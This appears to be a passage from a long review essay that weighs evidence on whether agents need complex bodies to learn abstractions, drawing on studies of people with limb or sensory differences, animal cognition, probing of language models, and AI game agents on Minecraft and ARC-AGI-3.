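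Studying people with damage to the motor system should help to decide between them. Some patients with Parkinson's disease or motor neurone disease have trouble recognising actions in pictures and mimes. But these diseases usually also affect other parts of the brain, as well as attention and other abilities, so the motor damage may not be the cause. Other patients can no longer perform actions properly but still recognise them normally. Researchers followed one of them, known as J.R., for three years while the parts of his brain that control movement wasted away. He found it increasingly hard to carry out actions, but he recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

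Like people with locked-in syndrome, J.R. had moved normally before he fell ill, so his case is evidence about using such concepts, not acquiring them.

### People born without arms

People born without limbs can provide evidence about how people acquire concepts. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review by Markus Ostarek and Roberto Bottini, explains that if a mental task requires simulating arm movements, people who have never had arms should do worse at it. If they do as well as everyone else, the simulation isn't necessary.

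Recognising an action requires abstraction, because "cutting with scissors" covers many different movements seen from many angles. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) tested this ability in eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms and 27 people with typical bodies. In one experiment, participants watched videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, and the researchers measured how much of each video they had to see before they recognised the action. The eight did as well as the comparison group.

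In the other experiment, the actor appeared only as a few moving dots at the main joints. Relative to the comparison group, the eight were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. In an earlier study of five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had found that two had no such difficulty, and concluded that vision alone is enough even for very sparse displays. They became more cautious after a new analysis, which showed that these two did slightly better with arm actions than with leg actions, but that about 30% of people with typical bodies have a larger advantage. They now think that people recognise actions by sight under ordinary conditions, but that silently imitating a movement helps when the picture is poor, perhaps because it keeps the movement in memory for longer.

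This result gives some support to Kadambi and colleagues' view that people are so good at seeing a human figure in a pattern of dots because they have experience of moving their own bodies. It counts against the stronger claim that nobody can understand an action without such experience. However, the sample had only eight people, and their bodies varied a lot. Three had no arms or hands, while one had fully working hands just below the shoulders. Many people born without arms also learn to eat, write or use tools with their feet. They may therefore know from experience what cutting is, since the concept doesn't depend on which limb holds the scissors.

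Research on faces supports the same conclusion. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise other people's expressions efficiently, though they have never been able to copy a smile. The researchers add that these people may have compensated with unusually good visual skills, and that other people might still use imitation to recognise expressions.

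Some tasks involving a limb do seem to depend on having had that limb. People take longer to decide whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand if the pictured hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (2020), Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues gave this task to people born with one hand, people who had lost a hand later and people with two hands. Those born with one hand made more errors, while those who had lost a hand performed much more like people with two. Growing up with two hands appears to help with judgements about hands. But knowledge of a particular body part is much less abstract than knowing what a container does.

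### What blind people know about colour

People can perceive colour only by sight, so it is a good test of whether they need a particular sense to learn about what that sense detects. People who have been blind from birth know a lot about colour. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours can be arranged in a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do.

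Blind people's understanding of colour goes beyond repeating what other people say. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) reports that blind and sighted people's understanding agrees more for natural kinds, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than for manufactured objects whose colour is arbitrary. In the first two cases, a person can understand why things of the same kind tend to share a colour. Someone who has never seen a stop sign, but knows that stop signs have to attract attention, can infer that they should all look alike.

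*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes two earlier studies that found gaps in blind people's knowledge of appearance. In one, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In the other, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. They could know that strawberries are red without treating redness as a useful way to tell fruits apart, which is sensible for someone who chooses fruit by touch and smell. The second result is one of the few findings here about exploiting an abstraction, and it suggests that people's senses affect which of their abstractions they use.

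Blind children can also give a word a more general meaning than its usual one. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli, who had learned the part of the meaning of "look" that doesn't depend on sight. She understood the word as an instruction to explore something with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she reached upwards and kept her head still, while sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces to the ceiling.

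The blind people in these studies still had bodies, so they could touch things and move around. They could also talk to sighted people, whose descriptions contain much of the information that sight would have given them. The studies therefore show that people can acquire abstract knowledge about colour without sight, as long as they have language and other senses. They can't show whether a system with language alone could do the same.

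### Dolphins and crows

If abstraction were useful because an animal can manipulate objects in many ways, animals with good hands should have a clear advantage over animals without them. Comparisons between species are much weaker evidence than the experiments on people, because species also differ in brain size, social life and evolutionary history. Researchers have also tended to test animals they already suspected of being clever.

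Dolphins have no hands and move objects mainly with their mouths, snouts and bodies. In 1984 Louis Herman and colleagues reported that they had taught two bottlenose dolphins, Akeakamai and Phoenix, to follow instructions in simple artificial languages. Akeakamai, whose language consisted of arm gestures, would take a surfboard to a person or push the person to the surfboard, depending on the order of the gestures. Both dolphins could also follow combinations they had not met before. To do this, they had to distinguish the thing to be moved from its destination, whatever the two things were. The dolphins could therefore act on a fairly abstract relation even though they had very few ways of handling objects.

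But results from two dolphins with years of intensive training are weak evidence about dolphins in general, and researchers disagree about how much the task has in common with language. Dolphins also have complex bodies, even without hands. They have few ways to handle objects, but they control a great many muscles, which gives them many primitive actions, and they navigate by echolocation.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs using only their beaks and feet. In 2002 researchers at Oxford reported that a captive crow called Betty bent straight pieces of wire into hooks to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Many people took this as a sign that she understood what hooks do. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend flexible sticks when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying an inherited habit to a new material.

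Hooded crows don't habitually use tools in the wild, but they too can recognize abstract relations. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained two of them to choose a card that matched a sample. Without further training, the birds then matched pairs by relation. For example, after seeing two identical shapes, they chose another pair of identical shapes over a pair of different shapes, even though neither pair looked like the sample. To answer, they only had to uncover one of two cups.

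In a more systematic comparison in 2013, Irmgard Teschke, Sabine Tebbich and colleagues gave problems about physical objects to two tool-using birds, New Caledonian crows and Galápagos woodpecker finches, and to a related species of each that doesn't use tools. The New Caledonian crows did better than their relatives, but the woodpecker finches did not. With only two pairs of species and different results for each, the study can't show whether using tools makes birds better at such problems. The species also differed far more in how they use their beaks than in the beaks themselves.

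## What models trained without a body learn about the physical world

People who have been blind from birth can learn about colour through language, but they also have other senses and a body. A language model trained only on text has only words. It learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. If it learns that orange is close to red or that Lima is south of Havana, it must get this from the way people write. Experiments can more easily show which facts about the world the model has learned than whether its words mean anything, a question known as the symbol grounding problem.

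### Colours, directions and places

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied models trained only on text and found that the similarities between their lists for colour words partly agreed with how similar the colours look to people. This agreement shows that a model has captured relations between colours, but not that it has matched each word to the right colour, because the similarities would be almost the same if every word stood for the opposite colour on the colour wheel.

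In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could match words to positions in an unfamiliar world. They gave GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI, small grids written out as text, with a few examples of which word described the position of a mark. GPT-3 could then often use direction words missing from the examples, while smaller models struggled. GPT-3 still did better than chance when the researchers rotated the whole grid, which makes it less likely that it was repeating something from its training text.

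In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used another method, called probing. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about the world from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Gurnee and Tegmark fed place names to Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and fitted a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the resulting activity. The probe then predicted fairly accurately the locations of places it had not been fitted on. Similar probes estimated when historical figures died and when works of art appeared.

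### What a name gives away

A probe can also score well because the text contains the answer. For example, most places whose names end in "-abad" are in South or Central Asia, so a program could learn to guess the region from the spelling alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares the scores of published probes with a floor, the score that simple methods reach using only the text. For places, those methods only counted short strings of letters in each name.

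The scores are values of $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The share of the possible improvement over the floor that a probe achieves is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For places around the world the floor is 0.61, so a probe that scores 0.91 achieves about 77% of the possible improvement over it. The published probes for places in the world and in the United States achieved between 63% and 77%, which spelling can't explain. The probes for New York City give no good evidence that Llama-2 has a map of the city. The floor there is about 0.33, because many entries contain the name of a borough or a number, and the published probes scored only 0.22 for the smallest version of Llama-2 and 0.36 for the largest.

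A low score can also be misleading. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A simple probe that labelled each square black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% Garg got by noting who had placed each disc and ignoring the flips. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues had a probe label each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and it was right 99% of the time, against a baseline of 81%. The first probe scored low because the model represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move, rather than by its colour.

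### Changing the activity

Even a score far above the floor shows only that the model's activity contains the information. The model may never use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes. When Li and colleagues changed the activity that represented a square on the Othello board, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

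In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and looked for patterns of activity that corresponded to six spatial relations. Probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the sentences state them. The researchers then added the pattern for one relation to the model's activity and asked the model where the object was.

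| Relation added | Answers that changed to match, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder because it is spread over several words, but that doesn't explain the failure with "behind", which is one word. They also report that opposite relations have opposite patterns, as in a real three-dimensional space. In the model's full activity, the patterns for "left" and "right" were roughly opposite, but those for "in front" and "behind" were almost unrelated. The patterns for "in front" and "behind" looked opposite only after the researchers compressed the activity to three dimensions.

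The researchers also counted a success whenever the model gave the right direction word, so they may have found patterns for the words "above" and "left" rather than for positions. A harder test would include questions whose answers depend on position, such as which object gets wet if someone pours water from above.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) looks for the activity that makes a model use the past tense for past years and the future tense for later ones. The researchers copied parts of the activity from one prompt into another and found a small part that carried the effect of the year. But in the early stages of processing, copying from prompts in which a four-digit number wasn't a date also worked more than 90% of the time. The activity therefore seems to represent any number that looks like a year. An intervention can prove that a model uses some internal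 quantity, but researchers can still be wrong about what it represents.

### How models and people rate words

The most detailed comparison between models and people covers 4,442 English words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate the words on 18 features that thousands of people had already rated:

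- Seven features did not ask directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine.
- Six concerned the senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five concerned movement of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

At first the models replied that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience each thing, so the task tests knowledge about people rather than the model's own experience.

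People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which each model met this standard. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text.

| Model | Training | Other features (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
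| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The study also compared how each model and each person grouped the words. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles when all the senses are considered. The two OpenAI models' groupings matched people's only slightly less well for the senses than for the first seven features, but much less well for movement. The two Google models' groupings matched people's poorly for both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between the two categories. The finding that models do worst on movement is therefore less general than the paper's summary suggests.

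The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write less about how they move than about what they see, which would leave a gap in the training text that more text could fill. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which would support the claim that an agent needs a body to acquire some abstractions. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

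### What images and human ratings add

GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, particularly on features related to sight. In an early version of the study (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*), the correlation with human ratings of how strongly people experience a word by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. The correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy the word is to imagine, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for how strongly people experience it through the feet and legs.

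In the published study, how closely a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Scores for touch also improved, perhaps because pictures reveal much about how things feel. But the companies changed more than the training images between models and published few details. There was also little room to improve on some features, such as pleasantness, where GPT-3.5's correlation with people was already 0.90.

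If images do help, that is evidence that a sense is useful but not that a body is, because the models learned from existing pictures and didn't choose where to look. Learning from images also doesn't guarantee good ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which can process images, and its ratings for sight had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08).

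The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings. On a test of 1,572 English words, its agreement with people about which words have similar links to the senses and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. These improvements fit the idea that the model mainly lacked information, since ratings for a few thousand words supplied much of what was missing.

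However, a version trained on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved at rating words. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how people use a rating scale. The ratings are also very coarse, so a model could predict that people associate "juggle" with the hands without having learned when to let go of the ball.

### What comes to mind

Stronger models have since replaced those. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a rating task with 751 nouns and 14 features, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The estimated maximum, based on how consistent people's ratings are, was about 0.87. Larger models did better, although ratings of sensory features were still the weakest.

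The researchers also collected the models' free responses to 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted them into those about senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and word associations. Groups of people agree closely on which words bring up which kinds of response, with an estimated correlation of 0.97. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often.

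On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit when they rated features and 32% when they listed properties, so the contrast isn't due to the choice of words. Models thus have much of this knowledge but don't bring it up where people would. That could matter for exploiting an abstraction, because an agent has to recall a relevant fact before it can use it. But free association about justice has no goal, and a model that doesn't mention feelings there may still consider them when planning a difficult conversation.

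Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that more text alone won't close the gap. In their results, models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people than models trained further as assistants, so part of the gap may also come from how companies teach models to answer.

### Tests of physical and spatial reasoning

Ratings and associations don't show whether a model can work out the answer to a physical problem. In 2019 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues released PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. One question asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and release the squeeze, so that suction lifts the yolk. People got about 95% right and the best models of the time about 77%. By 2023 the largest Llama-2 model scored about 83%. Working out the answer to the egg question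 requires an abstraction close to the one about containers, but someone may have described the trick online, so a model could also answer from memory.

For *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) generated 320,000 questions about 289 cities in 37 time zones, which made memorising less useful. Most of the eight open chat models they tested did well on questions only about time, but poorly when they had to connect time with place, such as working out the time in Lima from the time in Lagos. Larger models did better overall. These results suggest a limit to what we can conclude from the map in Llama-2, since a model may contain a city's location and still fail to combine it with another fact.

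These results do not describe the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the open models of early 2025. The newer models are also a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone, because they learn from images and from trial and error on tasks such as programming. If one of them reasons well about space, that is evidence against the need for a physical body, but it doesn't show whether training on text was enough.

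### Learning to experiment by imitation

Causes are harder to learn passively. Records of barometer readings and storms can't by themselves show that moving a barometer's needle won't bring rain. Ma and Narayanan make the stronger claim that a program without interaction could imitate patterns but not generalise beyond its training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could learn *how to find out* about causes just by imitating recorded experiments.

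The simulated world consisted of five variables, A to E. Some variables affected others, and these connections changed from one episode to the next. An agent could set any variable to a high or a low value, which gave it ten possible actions. In each episode, it had five steps to experiment and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible.

A program that solved this task perfectly produced the training data. It set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then chose the best action for the goal. The learning agent had to predict the program's next action and never acted during training. The training data also excluded every episode in which D affected E, even indirectly.

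The researchers then let the agent act in new episodes where D was the main route to changing E. The agent carried out its own experiments, discovered the link from D to E, which it had never met in training, and used it to get close to the best possible reward. To check whether the agent was using a shortcut, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E, the researchers compared its choices with two such shortcuts and two strategies based only on correlations. Its choices matched the perfect strategy much better than any of them.

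The method works because the agent learns a routine for discovering the connections, so it doesn't have to learn them in advance. The agent must be able to act at test time to use this routine, and a further experiment confirmed that watching was not enough. In another version with ten variables, a signal showed which five mattered, and the agent experimented on the right five even when it had never seen that combination in training.

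Explanations in words could also determine which feature agents relied on when the recordings were ambiguous. In one task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the data couldn't show which of the three mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by the feature explained.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which, for instance, the reward depended on colour or shape but never on texture. Chinchilla could then experiment in a new game, discover that texture determined the reward and choose accordingly, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

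The researchers note that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning in people, animals and artificial agents, and cite Held and Hein's kittens. They expect agents with some training by interaction to have more reliable strategies. Their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, unlike many in the real world. The experiment therefore refutes only the strong claim that an agent must act *while it learns* to acquire a general method for finding causes. The agent also had only ten actions, and what it had learned about experimenting was useful because those actions had different effects in each episode.

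### Knowledge borrowed from people with bodies

A supporter of embodiment can object that language models borrow their knowledge from people who have bodies. Llama-2 can contain a map of the world because people travelled, surveyed coastlines and wrote about where they had been. Harnad similarly suggests in *Language writ large* that some of the apparent depth of a model's answers comes from constraints already present in human language. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far language can be separated from sensory experience if language already carries so much of it.

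The objection is right about where the knowledge came from. Most language models have no body, but they learn from data produced by people who do. A few of the systems described above come close to having no body involved in their data either. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on games that a program generated by picking legal moves at random, and a program also produced the recorded experiments for the five-variable task. People wrote these programs, but nobody's bodily experience of a board or a causal system shaped the data. Both systems still acquired useful abstractions, although their worlds were tiny and followed exact rules.

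Facts about the physical world have to come from contact with it at some point, but that contact doesn't require a living body. Weather stations and satellites also collect data, and a model could learn from their records alone. Hardly anyone disputes that physical facts require a sensor somewhere, but this is a much weaker claim than saying each agent needs its own body.

An agent can still use knowledge it got from others, and that ability is what matters for the argument for complex bodies. For example, most people who know that Antarctica is cold have never been there, but they would use that knowledge to pack a coat if they went.

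Learning about the physical world from what people have written has two disadvantages. It is inefficient, since GPT-3 learned from text that Xu and colleagues estimate would take a human 20,000 years to read, while a child learns what a cup does in a few years from far fewer words. It is also limited to what people record. People rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass, because anyone with hands can find out by picking one up.

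## Software agents that act through a few simple commands

Many AI systems now act only by pressing keys, clicking or writing text. If premise 2 is right that a few simple actions leave little behaviour for abstract knowledge to change, these agents should do about as well without stored skills, written rules or models of their world as with them. Games are a good place to test this, because researchers can remove the skills, rules or models without changing the controls.

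### Minecraft and Pokémon

Minecraft is a world of blocks in which players dig up materials and craft tools. Containers can hold liquids there, so a player with a bucket can scoop up lava and carry it elsewhere. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues gave this task, among others, to Voyager, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Voyager chose its own goals, wrote a short program for each one, ran it and corrected it when something went wrong. It stored the programs that worked in a library so later programs could call them as single steps.

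To test the library, the researchers put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it for four items. The table gives the average number of rounds of writing and correcting code it needed when it succeeded.

| Item | Without the skill library | With the skill library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3 runs succeeded) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
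| Compass | 26 | 18 |

Another agent, AutoGPT, failed at all four items in every run. When the researchers gave it Voyager's library, it succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, so it benefited from skills a different agent had learned. However, three runs per item is very few. Voyager's programs also called ready-made functions for actions such as walking to a place or crafting an item, rather than pressing keys, so even its simplest commands were fairly high-level.

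Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised by trial and error inside that model without playing the actual game. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 key presses and mouse movements. Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. Agents that only imitated the recordings did worse on the harder items. The model predicts compressed video frames, which leave out detail, but it contains nothing as general as a statement about containers.

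Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, plays many different 3D games through a keyboard and mouse, with a Gemini model choosing the actions. When told to go to the house that is the colour of a ripe tomato, it infers that it should look for a red one. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, which had the same controls. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from general knowledge.

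Evidence from completed games has the same weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The game is played with ten buttons and takes people dozens of hours to finish. Battles depend on general facts, such as that water attacks work well against fire types. The model evidently knew enough to win, but we don't know how far it would have got if it had known less. It had probably also read guides to the game, which have been online for twenty years.

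### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of new puzzle games, most of which are hidden from AI developers, so a player can't look them up. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and is told which commands are available, but not what they do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals.

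A game offers some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. If each cell counts as a separate action, clicking alone adds 4,096, nearly twice as many as the seven-jointed robot arm has. Some games have no clicking. In LS20, the player has four direction keys, like the simplest grid agents. The player carries a symbol, which it must turn and recolour by touching certain markers, and it must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

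Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers tested the games with a program that issued random commands for a million steps, and required that it never complete any level after the first. Luck therefore isn't enough, although a player could in principle finish by systematic search. The scoring discourages that by comparing the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people took.

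People find these games harder than the slogan "100% solvable by humans" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, none of whom tried the same game twice. They finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. A score of 100% means completing every level about as efficiently as the median person *who completed it*. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

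### Scores with and without retained reasoning

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. Since then scores have depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations and commands between a model and a game and controls what the model remembers. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. Other harnesses also keep its private reasoning from earlier moves and summarise old material instead of deleting it.

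| Model | Standard harness (%) | Reasoning retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). They are the best scores at any reasoning setting. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after it first published the Astra results. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark series, considers general-purpose memory settings fair if developers didn't create them for this test.

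The model and controls are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model can carry forward. This includes abstract knowledge, such as a rule it has worked out about what a marker does, but also plans and records of what happened, so the table doesn't isolate the value of abstraction. OpenAI also changed two settings at once for GPT-5.6 Sol, retaining the reasoning and summarising old material.

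One of GPT-6 Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", reduces a picture of 4,096 cells to a position, a direction and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. With its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had understood a game's mechanics, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration even when it succeeded. This efficiency is what one would expect from applying a general rule.

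### Changing the model of the game

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly which parts of an agent's understanding matter. In this system, a language model writes its theory of a game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The system runs the program on every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions so the model can correct the program. The agent can then use the program to search for a good plan without making moves in the game. When it carries out the plan, it stops at the first result the program did not predict.

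With Claude Fable 5, this raised the score on the public games to 99.2%, from 58.7% with an ordinary coding setup in which the same model could write notes and run code. The researchers then removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9 |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8 |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3 |
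| No planning inside the program | 59.2 |
| No stopping at a failed prediction | 52.4 |

The game LS20 is the most telling example because it has only four moves. On its fifth level, an agent that planned with its program needed 65 actions. An agent without the planning tools needed 233, although its program had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves. Both agents had learned an accurate description of the game, but the first could use it better. The complete system also helped in text-only games, where GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 with it and 11 with a basic harness.

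LS20 also shows that a wrong abstraction can hurt the performance of an agent with four keys. On the second level, the version that didn't stop at failed predictions assumed that refuelling stations work more than once. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign of trouble, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found that writing the theory as a program helped less consistently. He compared four agents, all of which had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third was repeatedly asked to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth had to simplify too and received tools for checking its program against past observations.

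| Score on the public games (%) | Words only | Plus a program | Plus simplifying | Plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The third column comes closest to measuring abstraction, since the requests told the agent to drop distinctions that the evidence didn't require. The requests raised the score by 3 to 8 points in three of the four rows and lowered it by 3 in the row with the weakest setting. These differences are suggestive at best, because each agent played each game only once and the requests also gave it more time to think. The program mattered less with a stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent that wrote only words completed every public level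 with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

Building a model of a game has drawbacks too. Lehmann (2026) argues in *Tycho* that an agent has to decide when a model is worth building and when to act without one. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a level with an inadequate theory that fails on the next level, while every experiment to test the theory uses moves and lowers the score. Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* a competition entry that saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, but Frieder credits a combination of many design choices rather than any single one.

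All these experiments compare better and worse abstractions. None tests an agent with no abstractions, and such a test would be hard to design, because a language model that writes nothing down still has a concept of a wall. The closest comparison is the program that issued random commands, which couldn't pass a second level in a million steps. The 25 public games are also the easiest part of the benchmark, and some newer models may have been trained on them. Results on the hidden games are better evidence that AI can now solve such games, but most of the experiments used the public ones.

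### Proofs and proteins

Work on computers offers fewer controlled comparisons, but the tasks are much closer to ones people are paid to do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. This kind of work has traditionally been very slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

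One of the proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing every input would be impossible, since there are more than $10^{240}$ different inputs of just 100 bytes. A proof has to treat enormous numbers of inputs as one case, for example by showing that a counter never passes the end of a list whatever the list contains. Abstraction is therefore the only practical way to succeed at this task, and the agent's only action is writing text for a program to check.

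In protein design, text that a model writes can be turned into a physical molecule. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in an alphabet of 20 letters. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratories made and tested the proteins, and those based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. A random string of letters would almost certainly fail, so the models must have used some kind of knowledge. But specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result doesn't show exactly how much general knowledge contributed.

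### Are these rich actions in disguise?

A defender of the argument for complex bodies can object that the protein designer's actions only look simple. It relies on machines that assemble DNA, instruments that measure binding and people who run both. On this view, a keyboard connected to the world's machines and people provides a rich set of actions, so the designer's successes are no evidence against premise 2.

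The objection is right about the laboratory. If the staff stopped reading the model's messages, the same key presses would produce no proteins, and knowing how proteins bind would lose most of its practical value. What the keys are connected to matters far more than how many there are. But this is an argument for reach, the range of results an agent can bring about, rather than for a complex body. An agent can get reach through a physical body, a network connection or a colleague willing to follow instructions. A complex body doesn't guarantee reach, since a robot arm bolted to the floor of an empty room can bring about very little.

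The objection also doesn't explain LS20 or the proofs. The game's four keys affect only a small program, and a proof checker just accepts a proof or reports an error. If LS20's rules count as a complex body because they give the four keys varied effects, then the term covers any situation in which different actions lead to usefully different results. Abstract knowledge does help only in such situations, but that isn't a reason to give an agent a robot body.

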